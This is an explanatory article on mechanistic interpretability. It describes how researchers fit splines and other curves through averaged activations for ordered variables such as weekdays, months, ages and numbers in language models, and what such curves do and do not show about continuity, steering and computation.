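# Interpolating continuous variables along curves in neural network activation space

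## What does it mean to interpolate a variable in activation space?

Interpolating a variable in activation space means estimating a neural network's internal state for one value of a quantity from its states for neighbouring values. Researchers give the network inputs that differ in one ordered quantity, such as the day of the week, a person's age or the position of a car. They record the internal state for each value, draw a smooth curve through the recorded states in order, and take a point on the curve between two of them as a candidate for the state at a value in between. The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal quantities of trained networks do.

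A smooth curve can be drawn through any set of points, but the part between two points may not represent anything in the network. Researchers disagree about whether it does even for the best-known example, the days of the week.

### Activations and anchors

A language model such as Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of 32 layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running list at a token's position is called the residual stream. An activation is the list's values at one layer and one position while the model processes one input. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, an activation has 2,048 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space called activation space.

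What an activation represents depends on its layer and token position. At the word "Monday" in an early layer, the activation mostly reflects that word and the preceding text. At the last token of a question in a late layer, it relates more to the answer the model is about to give.

The weekdays will serve as the running example. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" With seven starting days and offsets from one to seven there are 49 such questions, seven for each answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both lead to Wednesday. Take the activation at layer 28 for each question whose answer is Wednesday, and average:

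c(Wednesday) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₇) / 7

This average is the anchor for Wednesday, which the papers mostly call a centroid. The seven questions have different starting days and offsets and share only the answer, so averaging tends to remove the differences and keep what is associated with "Wednesday". Repeating this for the other days gives seven anchors in total.

An anchor depends on how the researcher sorts the prompts. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", sorted them by the day named, and took activations at the day's token in layer 2. Their anchors also form a ring, but this ring represents a word the model has just processed, while the other ring represents an answer it is about to produce, so the two may behave differently.

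### From seven points to a loop

The seven anchors lie in calendar order around a closed loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday and across from Thursday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found weekday circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, so the pattern is not specific to one model.

Researchers join the points into a curve with a cubic spline, a chain of cubic pieces that meet without a kink. Because the week repeats, the last piece runs from Sunday back to Monday. The intrinsic coordinate u measures how far around the loop a point lies, with Monday at u = 0, Tuesday at 1/7, Wednesday at 2/7 and so on. If σ(u) is the point on the curve at u, then σ(0) is the Monday anchor, σ(1/7) is the Tuesday anchor, and σ(1/14) is the interpolated point halfway between them. The spline formula computes this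 interpolated point from the seven anchors and their order, without a prompt that produces it.

Averaging the two anchors directly would give another halfway point, on the straight line between them. The choice makes little difference for neighbouring days. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the straight-line midpoint of Monday and Tuesday would be 90% of the radius from the centre. The straight-line midpoint of Monday and Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day of the week, whereas the midpoint along the curve would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

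### Why a bent curve is awkward for the usual picture

Activation space is usually described with straight lines rather than curves. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a concept as a direction, and moving further in that direction means more of the concept. Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is the sum of a small number of such representations. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists supporting evidence that includes linear representations of place and time in language models, and a "truth direction" along which a simple readout separates true statements from false ones on many topics.

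Placing the weekdays in order along a straight line would put Monday and Sunday six steps apart, even though they are adjacent in the calendar. A quantity that does not repeat, such as age or length, could lie on a straight line without this distortion, but experiments show that it often does not.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts the characters in a line of text to determine when to break the line. The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a variable off the activations by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Although the linear probe was accurate,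 these 150 anchors lay along a twisting curve, not a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance.

A linear probe can recover a variable accurately even when the variable is represented along a curve. A spiral staircase turns as it rises, but because it gains height at a steady rate, height alone is enough to identify each step. Similarly, a curve can advance evenly in one direction while bending in others, and a linear probe can read the variable from that one direction. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives this reason for the success of linear probes on curved representations: the probe works as long as the value is a linear function of the activations along the curve. A good probe score is therefore evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't establish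 the shape of the representation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) revealed the six dimensions. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers use it to plot activations in two or three dimensions and to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting anything; Wurgaft and colleagues reduced theirs to 64. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in the space, often thousands, whereas the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the object, which is one for any curve, however much it winds.

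How much of the linear hypothesis survives depends on which version one means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. Modell and colleagues work with a roomier member of the family, in which each concept f has a whole subspace to itself and an activation is a sum over the concepts present:

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) · v_f(x)

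Here ρ_f(x) measures how strongly the concept is present in input x, and v_f(x) is a unit vector in that concept's subspace. If v_f is the same for every input, this is the ordinary hypothesis that each concept has one direction. If v_f may change with the value of the concept, it can trace out a loop as the day goes from Monday to Sunday, and "weekday" is still one term in a sum. So a bent curve contradicts the claim that a concept is a single direction, but activations can still be sums of separate parts.

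The difference matters for steering, which means changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. The standard recipe adds a fraction of the difference between two anchors. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that reads a list of random numbers and infers their average. To steer the model from an average of 300 towards 500, the recipe subtracts the anchor for 300 from the anchor for 700 and adds half of the result to the activation. This brings the activation to 500 if the anchors lie on a line, but if they lie on a curve, the activation leaves the curve and may not correspond to any average. Steering along the fitted curve keeps the activation at σ(u) for some u, plus the part specific to the prompt.

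### Geometry, continuity and computation

Papers use fitted curves to support claims that differ considerably in strength, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

The anchors' positions are enough to test whether they lie in order. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed tour through their seven weekday anchors followed the calendar in every case they fitted. Seven points have 360 possible closed tours, so the match is unlikely to be chance.

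Continuity is the claim that points between the anchors represent intermediate values, so that σ(1/14) would represent something between Monday and Tuesday. The curve is not evidence for this, because a spline fills the gaps between anchors whatever the network does. A spline through anchors for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would also have a precisely defined point halfway from cat to dog, but that point would have no meaning. Gupta and colleagues call continuity the continuous manifold assumption and ask for two kinds of evidence: ordinary inputs should produce activations in the gaps, and an activation in a gap should affect the rest of the network as an intermediate value would.

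The strongest claim is that the network uses the arrangement to compute its answers. But neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, as Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* points out, and a model that learns these regularities can form a circle of months even if it never reasons with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has such a circle, but that to find the month six months after August, it appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 as it would with ordinary numbers and then convert 14 to February. Engels and colleagues had concluded from experiments on related models that the circle does take part in the calculation. Only interventions can decide between such accounts, because later layers may ignore a structure that a probe can read.

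A network can compute with the ring without representing the points between the days, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model added days by rotating the ring. "Two days after" would be a turn of two sevenths, which moves each anchor exactly onto another anchor, so the arithmetic would never use the points in between. Conversely, a model might place "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday while nothing downstream responds to the shift.

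### Variables with gaps and samples with gaps

How to test continuity depends on the variable. In the experiment with lists of random numbers, Sarfati and colleagues drew the numbers from normal distributions with nine different means, spaced 50 apart from 300 to 700, which serve as the anchors. Any mean in between is equally valid, so anyone who doubts the curve between 300 and 350 can generate lists with a mean of 325 and see where the activations fall.

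The position of a car is another variable of this kind. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, whose position can be any number from −1.2 to 0.6. For convenience, they divided that range into bins and averaged the activations within each bin. The car can also be anywhere between two bin centres, and the network can be shown frames of it there.

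The weekday variable has no value between Monday and Tuesday, so no question has one as its answer. Before anyone can test σ(1/14), the point halfway between the two days, they have to propose what it would represent. It could be midnight, or a state of uncertainty in which the model considers each day equally likely. These proposals require different prompts, and a negative result for one doesn't rule out the other. Modell and colleagues assume a continuous one-to-one match between a concept's values and its representations. Under that assumption, a range of numbers must appear as a curve and a circular quantity as a loop, but a concept with seven separate values appears as seven separate points. If the model treats "weekday" as seven separate values, the ring is only a product of the spline. Engels and colleagues noted that the weekday activations they had found clustered at the corners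 of a heptagon with nothing in between, and then looked for phrases that might fill the space.

Character counts fall between these cases. No line of text is 41.5 characters long, but there are 150 counts, so a researcher can fit the curve to some of them and check it against the rest. The seven weekdays provide far fewer points for fitting and checking.

A model may represent a continuous variable as discrete categories. A model that learns from language, for example, could sort a smooth range of colours into the few that have common names. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) raises this possibility for models that take both images and text, and tests it on sequences of eleven images that change gradually, for instance from yellow through orange to red. The models' internal representations were consistent with continuity.

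## How is a curve fitted through the anchors?

Researchers fit the curve the same way whether the variable is continuous or has gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues, who describe the procedure in an appendix, collect activations for a set of questions, reduce them to 64 dimensions with PCA and average them by answer to get the anchors. Then they give each anchor a coordinate and fit a cubic spline through them, one dimension at a time. The anchors' positions come from the network's activations, but the curve between them depends on the coordinates and spline that the analyst chooses.

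### From questions to anchors

Llama 3.1 8B had to answer short addition questions about four variables. Besides the weekday questions, it had to name the month a few months after a given month, the letter one or two places after a given letter, and the age of Bob, who is some years older than Alice.

| Variable | Anchors | Questions | Questions per anchor | Spline | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
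| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 7 | periodic | angle |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 7 | periodic | angle |
| Letters C to Z | 24 | 48 | 2 | natural ends | place in the order |
| Ages 10 to 100 | 91 | 909 | 10 (9 for age 10) | natural ends | place in the order |

The activations come from the last token of each question at layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues picked a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. They ran PCA on all of a task's activations together and kept the top 64 of 4,096 directions.

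How well averaging isolates the answer depends on the set of questions. Each weekday anchor is the average over seven questions, which include each starting day once and each offset once. Suppose each starting day adds its own vector to the activation, regardless of the answer. Every anchor then contains the mean of these seven vectors, which shifts the whole ring without changing its shape.

The month questions lack this balance. Their offsets also stop at seven, so questions with the answer December start from May to November, and those with the answer January start from June to December. Any trace of the starting month would shift in calendar order along with the answer, and averaging would make it part of the ring. The same applies to ages, where the anchor for 40 averages questions in which Alice is between 30 and 39. Part of the fitted curve could therefore reflect the starting value.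 Extending the month offsets to twelve would restore the balance for months.

### The spline equations

To fit a curve, Wurgaft and colleagues must first give each anchor a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the anchor's place in the order. For weekdays and months, whose anchors lie near a circle in the plane of the first two principal components, u is the anchor's angle around the centre of that plane.

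The spline then handles each of the 64 dimensions separately, as a graph of that coordinate's value against u. Between two neighbouring anchors the graph is a cubic polynomial, which has four coefficients. Seven anchors on a loop need seven pieces, so each dimension has 28 unknowns. Each piece must pass through the anchors at both of its ends, which gives 14 conditions. At each of the seven joins, the two pieces must have the same slope and the same second derivative, which gives 14 more.

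An open curve through the 24 letters has 23 pieces and 92 coefficients, but only 90 conditions to determine them, because the first and last anchors each belong to one piece and so have no derivatives to match. A natural spline adds the missing two conditions by setting the second derivative to zero at both ends, so the curve straightens out as it reaches C and Z.

Nobody needs to solve for the coefficients directly. Let cᵢ be the value of anchor i in one dimension, uᵢ its coordinate, hᵢ = uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ the gap to the next anchor, and Mᵢ the unknown second derivative at anchor i. The matching conditions then reduce to one linear equation per anchor:

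hᵢ₋₁Mᵢ₋₁ + 2(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)Mᵢ + hᵢMᵢ₊₁ = 6[(cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ)/hᵢ − (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/hᵢ₋₁]

The right-hand side measures how much the straight-line slope changes at anchor i. For natural ends, the first and last M are zero, and the equation applies to the anchors between them. For a periodic spline, it applies to every anchor and the indices wrap round, so Sunday's next neighbour is Monday.

With the M's in hand, the curve between anchors i and i + 1 is

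σ(u) = (1 − t)cᵢ + t·cᵢ₊₁ − (hᵢ²/6)·[((1 − t) − (1 − t)³)Mᵢ + (t − t³)Mᵢ₊₁]

where t runs from 0 at the first anchor to 1 at the second. The first two terms are the straight line between the anchors, and the rest is a correction for the bend.

Mathematicians favour this curve because it has the smallest total squared second derivative, ∫|σ″(u)|² du, of all curves through the same anchors at the same coordinates, and is in that sense the smoothest. Nothing about training a network implies that its activations should minimise this quantity.

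### A worked example

Take four anchors on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a period of 4. All the gaps are 1. The first dimension has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and the four equations are

M₃ + 4M₀ + M₁ = −12

M₀ + 4M₁ + M₂ = 0

M₁ + 4M₂ + M₃ = 12

M₂ + 4M₃ + M₀ = 0

The solution is M₀ = −3, M₁ = 0, M₂ = 3 and M₃ = 0. Halfway between two anchors, t is ½ and the correction is −(Mᵢ + Mᵢ₊₁)/16. The first dimension is therefore ½ + 3/16 = 0.6875 halfway between the first two anchors. The second dimension has the same value by symmetry, so the curve passes through (0.6875, 0.6875), which is 0.972 from the centre. The midpoint of the straight line, or chord, between the two anchors is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.707 from the centre.

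More anchors bring the spline closer to the circle. With seven anchors, the spline's halfway points have a radius of 0.998, compared with 0.90 for the straight-line midpoints. With twelve, the spline's radius at the halfway points is 0.9998.

The equations are linear, so every point on the curve is a weighted sum of the anchors. With seven equally spaced coordinates, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is

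σ(1/14) ≈ 0.60[c(Mon) + c(Tue)] − 0.13[c(Sun) + c(Wed)] + 0.04[c(Sat) + c(Thu)] − 0.02·c(Fri)

The negative weights on Sunday and Wednesday push the point outwards from the chord. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the coordinates, so they would be the same for any model or layer, or for seven random points.

### Order and coordinates

The equations have a solution for any order of the anchors. If the four anchors in the example are ordered (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), the spline is just as smooth and still passes through all of them, but it crosses the centre of the circle between the first two. The order can also produce a loop where the anchors contain none. In six dimensions, the anchors for the seven days of the week can all be equally far from one another, so that no day is closer to its calendar neighbours than to the other days. A periodic spline through them in calendar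 order is still a closed loop, and its points halfway between consecutive anchors lie at 0.85 of the anchors' distance from the centre.

So the order needs a check that doesn't depend on the spline. When the coordinate is an angle, the anchors determine the order, and a day out of place would be visible. Gupta and colleagues instead imposed calendar order, giving each day one seventh of the loop, and relied on their test showing that the shortest closed tour visits the days in the same order. Wurgaft and colleagues impose the order for letters and ages, and the fit alone doesn't test that order.

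Even when the anchors are in the right order, their coordinates affect the curve, and equally spaced coordinates for unequally spaced anchors can add a bend that the anchors' positions don't justify. Suppose three anchors lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 10. With coordinates 0, 1 and 2, the second derivative M₁ at the middle anchor satisfies 4M₁ = 48, so M₁ = 12. Halfway between the first two anchors, the natural spline has the value ½ − 12/16 = −0.25, so the curve moves backwards from 0 before turning towards 1. If the coordinates are instead the distances 0, 1 and 10, the spline is the straight line itself, and its value halfway between the first two anchors is 0.5.

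Real weekday anchors are also unevenly spaced, though much less so. In sentences that gave a time and a day, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring days of 44.33° to 59.81°, compared with 51.43° for even spacing. If each gap gets one seventh of the range of u, a step in u covers about 35% more of the circle in the widest gap than in the narrowest. Measurements of how fast the output changes over equal steps of u have to allow for this difference.

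Angles even out the steps if the loop appears in the first two components. In the same sentences, the first component mostly followed the clock time and the weekday ring lay in the second and third, so the angle in the first two would have mixed the day with the hour. The angle also measures progress only within one plane, so equal angles do not mean equal distances if the loop rises and falls in other dimensions.

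Arc length, the distance along the curve, avoids both problems. It can't be measured until a curve exists, so an analyst would first fit a curve using the straight-line distances between anchors, then measure its arc lengths and use them to fit again. The analyst can measure a curve by cutting it into short pieces and adding up their lengths. Wurgaft and colleagues use 150 pieces between each pair of anchors when they compare distances, but they don't use arc length as the coordinate for fitting.

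The coordinate also determines which value a point on the curve represents. For ages, if u is place in the order, u halfway between 40 and 41 represents 40.5 years, whereas if u is arc length, it marks the point halfway along the curve between the two anchors. These points differ if the activation changes faster just after a birthday than just before the next one, and choosing between them is a guess until someone tests it.

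### Exact or smooth

In all of their language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues make the curve pass exactly through every anchor, so it reproduces any noise the anchors contain. Each letter anchor averages only two questions, and noise in one anchor bends the curve towards it. The disturbance spreads to the pieces further along, alternating in sign and shrinking to about 27% of its size with each additional anchor. The same decay limits the effect of the end conditions. In the four-anchor example, using natural ends instead of periodic ones would reduce the radius at the first halfway point from 0.972 to 0.890, but in a curve through 91 ages the choice hardly matters except near ages 10 and 100.

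A smoothing spline doesn't have to touch the anchors. It minimises a sum of two penalties:

Σ wᵢ|cᵢ − σ(uᵢ)|² + λ∫|σ″(u)|² du

The first term penalises distance from the anchors, with a weight wᵢ for each, and the second penalises bending. At λ = 0, the curve is the exact spline. As λ grows, an open curve approaches the best-fitting straight line, whereas a closed curve shrinks towards a single point because a loop cannot be straight. In the four-anchor example with equal weights, λ = 1/24 is enough to reduce the radius at the anchors from 1 to 0.8. A point taken from a smoothed ring therefore lies inside the ring of actual averages.

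Wurgaft and colleagues used smoothing for the network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. They let the car drive 100 times, for at most 200 steps each, and sorted the frames into 100 bins by position. They then fitted a smoothing spline through the averages of the non-empty bins. They weighted each bin by the square root of its number of frames, so positions the car seldom reached had less influence.

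Binning also distorts the curve slightly, because the average of a curved stretch lies inside the bend. If a circle is covered evenly and cut into ten bins, the bin averages lie at 0.984 of its radius. With 100 bins the figure is 0.9998, so the effect is negligible for the car unless the curve turns very sharply somewhere.

### Dimensions and the number of prompts

The choice of 64 dimensions matters little. Forty-nine activations vary in at most 48 directions around their average, so reducing the weekday data to 64 dimensions loses no information. The seven anchors span at most six dimensions. Every point on the spline is a weighted sum of the anchors, with weights that add up to 1, so the curve stays within those six dimensions regardless of the size of the surrounding space. Gupta and colleagues fitted their spline in all 4,096 dimensions of the same model. For the same prompts and coordinates,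 the two procedures would give the same weekday curve.

With more anchors, the reduction can lose information. The 91 ages could span 90 dimensions, and 64 components may not capture them all. But keeping more components would overwrite more of the prompt's activation during steering, because Wurgaft and colleagues replace these components and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The random variation in an anchor falls with the square root of the number of questions used for it. Two questions reduce it to 71% of the variation between single questions, seven to 38% and ten to about a third. These figures assume that the differences between questions are random, but for months, letters and ages they are partly systematic. Asking the same unbalanced questions in more wordings would reduce the random variation but leave the slight systematic error in the anchors' positions.

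A curve can also be fitted through probes instead of average activations. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of random numbers with nine different means, and fitted one spline through the nine average activations and another through probes. To get the probes, they trained a classifier to tell the nine means apart, which produces one vector of weights for each mean. They computed how similar each pair of these vectors is, used a method close to PCA to turn the similarities into a position for each mean in a few dimensions, and ran a spline through the nine positions. A point on this second curve converts back into a mixture of the nine probe vectors, which serves as a steering direction for a mean between two of the nine. The second curve describes how to read the mean from an activation, and it can have a different shape from the curve on which the activations lie.

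### Two variables at once

A position on a map needs two coordinates, so a curve, which has only one, is not enough. Wurgaft and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional case by placing ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" on the points of a 5 × 5 grid and giving Llama a random walk over it, written out as 2,048 nouns. The nouns have no prior association with their neighbours on the grid, but the model can learn the layout from the walk. Averaging the last-token activations for each grid position gives 25 anchors.

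They join these anchors with a thin-plate spline, which does for a surface what a cubic spline does for a curve. The name comes from the shape that a thin metal plate takes when one pins it at a few points. In each dimension of activation space the surface has the form

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + Σ wᵢ·k(|x − xᵢ|), with k(r) = r² log r

Here x is a position on the grid and xᵢ is the position of anchor i. The first three terms are a flat plane, and each term in the sum adds a dent or bump around one anchor. The 25 weights and three plane coefficients make 28 unknowns, and requiring the surface to pass through the anchors gives 25 equations. The other three equations require the weights to add up to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by either grid coordinate of its anchor. This keeps the bumps from duplicating the plane. The solution is the surface through the anchors with the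 least bending energy, which is the integral of its squared second derivatives.

A second experiment used 81 nouns arranged on a cylinder, with nine positions around it and nine along it. The fitted surface therefore has to join up with itself around the cylinder but not along its length. Wurgaft and colleagues copied every anchor twice, one full turn forwards and one full turn back, so that anchors near the seam have the right neighbours on both sides. They also removed the plane's slope in the direction around the cylinder, because a constant slope would keep the surface from meeting itself after a full turn.

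Fitting a surface, unlike fitting a curve, requires deciding how much of the first variable counts as equal to one unit of the second. This choice affects a thin-plate spline, which changes if only one coordinate is stretched, though not if the coordinates are rotated. The natural choice is obvious on a square grid, but it wouldn't be for a surface over age and income, for example.

### The helix and the principal curve

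Instead of joining anchors, one can start from a formula and adjust it to the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for the numbers from 0 to 99. They gave three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, additions such as "a + b =" and modelled the activation at the token for the first number as

helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

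with the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period this is an ordinary helix, in which the cosine and sine go round a circle while the term a moves steadily along the axis. With four periods there are four circles that share one axis. C is a matrix with a row for each dimension of activation space and a column for each of the nine terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark first reduced the activations to 100 dimensions and then found C by linear regression.

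The researchers took the periods partly from the activations and partly from arithmetic. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360, though the peak at 2 disappears if one analyses 361 numbers instead of 360. They added a period of 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base ten. One reason to stop at 99 was that the activations jump abruptly along their main direction of variation at 100, as if three-digit numbers had a separate representation.

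The helix is much less flexible than a spline. An exact spline through 100 numbers has 100 adjustable values in each dimension, so it can pass through any set of anchors, even shuffled ones. The helix has only nine adjustable values in each dimension, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted it after shuffling the numbers, it was useless for predicting sums.

They measured the fit by its effect on the model's output rather than by distance. They gave the model the prompt "a′ + b =", where a′ is a wrong first number, and replaced the activation at a′ with the one the formula gives for the right number, a. If the formula keeps the information the model needs for the addition, the model's raw score for the token a + b should go up. At the best layer of GPT-J, inserting the real activation for a raised this score by 8.34 on average over 100 pairs of prompts. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86%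 as much. The circles without the linear term raised it by 6.83, the nine leading principal components of the real activation by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09.

The comparison with the principal components is the most informative, because they come from the real activation and have as many dimensions as the helix. On other tasks the helix does worse than they do. It scored 4.55 on dividing by 5, against 5.24 for the principal components, and 5.16 on multiplying by 1.5, against 6.65. GPT-J's activations therefore contain something about numbers that the helix formula leaves out. A good fit also doesn't show whether the models add by turning the helix.

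Using a formula also means guessing the values between whole numbers, even if it fits the whole numbers perfectly. A cosine with period 10 and one with period 10/11 are equal at every whole number, because the second completes one more full turn per step. Halfway between whole numbers they have opposite signs (0.95 and −0.95 at a = 0.5), so we can't distinguish them using only activations for whole numbers. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the regression can't determine its coefficient at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the slower wave, with period 10, as nearly everyone would, which reflects the same preference for smoothness as using a spline.

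The general problem of running a curve through the middle of a cloud of points is older than language models. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Werner Stuetzle introduced principal curves in 1989 as a bent counterpart to the first principal component. A principal curve f has the property that each of its points is the average of all the data for which it is the nearest point on the curve:

f(u) = E[X | the nearest point of the curve to X is f(u)]

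To find a principal curve, a program starts with the straight line of the first principal component and assigns each data point to the nearest place on it. It then replaces the line with a smoothed average of the points assigned to each place, and repeats both steps until the curve stops changing. An activation curve also consists of averages in order, but the activations are grouped by label instead of by closeness to the curve. This makes the activation curve easier to compute and ties each point on it to a known value, but it requires labels. Newer methods that learn the curve try to work without them.

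### The behaviour curve

Wurgaft and colleagues fit a second curve to the model's outputs, to compare with the first. For each weekday question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. They add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each day, such as "Monday" and "monday", and put the remaining probability into a class called "other". This gives eight numbers that add up to 1. They then average these numbers over the seven questions with the same answer to get one distribution for each day.

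They then take the square root of every probability. Under ordinary distance, a rise from 0 to 1% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first makes an impossible outcome possible and the second changes almost nothing. The square root rises by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.007 in the second. The ordinary distance between the roots, divided by the square root of two, is the Hellinger distance.

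The squares of the roots add up to 1, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, in eight dimensions. A spline through these points would cut through the inside of the sphere, where the squares no longer add up to 1. For example, suppose one distribution gives Monday 90% and Tuesday 10%, and another gives the reverse. Their roots are about (0.949, 0.316) and (0.316, 0.949). The point halfway between them is about (0.632, 0.632). Squaring its coordinates gives each day 40%, so 20% of the probability is missing.

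To prevent this, Wurgaft and colleagues fit the spline on a flat space that touches the sphere at one point, much as a map touches a globe. The point of contact b is the average of the day points, stretched to length 1. If q is one of the day points and α the angle between q and b, its place on the flat map is

t = (α / sin α)·(q − cos α·b)

This vector points from b towards q, and its length is the distance from b to q along the sphere. The spline runs through the seven vectors t. To turn a point on the spline back into a distribution, one travels the distance |t| along the sphere in the direction of t,

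q = cos|t|·b + sin|t|·t/|t|

and squares each coordinate. In the example with two days, b is (0.707, 0.707), the two distributions lie 26.6° to either side, and the halfway point is b itself, which gives 50% to each day.

Like any flat map of a globe, this one distorts some distances. It shows distances from b correctly but stretches the others. If the model were certain of every answer, any two days would be 90° apart on the sphere and about 15% further apart on the map. The method also guarantees that the squared coordinates add up to 1, but the coordinates themselves can be negative, so a small overshoot below zero becomes a small positive probability when squared.

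If Llama were certain of every answer, each of the seven distributions would put all its probability on a different day. They would all be equally far apart, and the spline would draw its loop through points that have no circular order. The outputs form a ring because Llama leaves a little probability on the neighbouring days. The behaviour curve for weekdays therefore depends on these small probabilities, which the square roots magnify.

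The network for the car doesn't output probabilities, so Wurgaft and colleagues computed some from its activations. They measured the distance from a given activation to each of 128 evenly spaced positions on the activation curve, then converted these distances into probabilities with a softmax, which here gives nearer positions higher values and makes all the values add up to 1. The behaviour curve for the car is a smoothing spline through the averages of these distributions. Because the distributions are computed from the activations and the fitted activation curve, the two curves would agree to some extent even if the rest of the network ignored the car's position.

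## Which ordered variables lie on curves, and why do the curves bend?

Researchers have found ordered arrangements of anchors for weekdays, months, years, ages, temperatures and colours, and for quantities not named in the text, such as a model's uncertainty about the next token. Nearly all of these arrangements bend. Much of the bending follows from the similarity between activations for values close together in the order. For calendar words, this similarity comes at least partly from the models' training text.

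### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles in 2024 with a search that used no calendar labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They sorted the dictionary vectors for layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the results with PCA. One cluster responded to weekdays, one to months and one to years of the twentieth century, and in each the points lay in order around a ring. They also found rings for weekdays and months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B.

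The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active, regardless of the day. Points with stronger activity lie further from the centre, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

Engels and colleagues also scored each cluster on whether its points form a truly two-dimensional object. A cluster scores badly if some rotation of the axes makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It also scores badly if most of its points are near zero along some direction, as they would be if the cluster represented separate on-off concepts. The three calendar clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

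The circles also appear without a sparse autoencoder. In questions such as "Two days from Monday is", the activations at the day's token form a ring in the top two components of layer 30 of Mistral 7B, and activations for months do the same in layer 5 of Llama 3 8B. GPT-2 also has the circles, but success at calendar arithmetic doesn't explain them, because the model answers only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing a day or month at random.

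### From years to a model's own uncertainty

The GPT-2 activations for the years of the twentieth century look like a ring in two dimensions, although 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Modell and colleagues plotted the same activations in three dimensions and found an open curve that winds through all three, with the years in almost perfect order along it. The weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B also weave up and down in a third dimension. Modell and colleagues found loops for colour names and for the 365 dates of the year too, but in the output of an OpenAI text-embedding model, which returns one vector for a whole text, rather than in activations from inside a language model.

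Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentence templates with a slot for an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, filled the slot with many values and ran PCA on the activations. Ages and temperatures formed smooth curves, and days formed a cycle. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running round the bowl and lightness as the other dimension. The researchers describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. Their evidence is mostly visual, and they chose concepts they expected to vary smoothly, so we can't infer from their results how common curves are among ordered variables in general.

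A variable need not correspond to any word. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied the entropy of a model's prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. They divided entropy into bins and averaged the layer 21 activations within each bin, then did the same for surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own prediction. The averages traced ordered curves for both variables. Steering towards points on the entropy curve hardly changed the entropy of the output, whereas the representation of surprise did affect it. Entropy is therefore a weak case, because the rest of the network seems to make little use of the curve even though its order is clear.

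Some ordered variables lie on curves that bend only a little. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through Claude 3.5 Haiku's layers, once by the number of characters left on the line and once by the length of the next word, each from 1 to 15. Both sets of anchors had only moderate curvature. The short range plausibly explains this, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. A 30° arc of a circle departs from its chord by only 7% of the chord's length, while a half circle departs by 50%.

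| Variable | Model and layer | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
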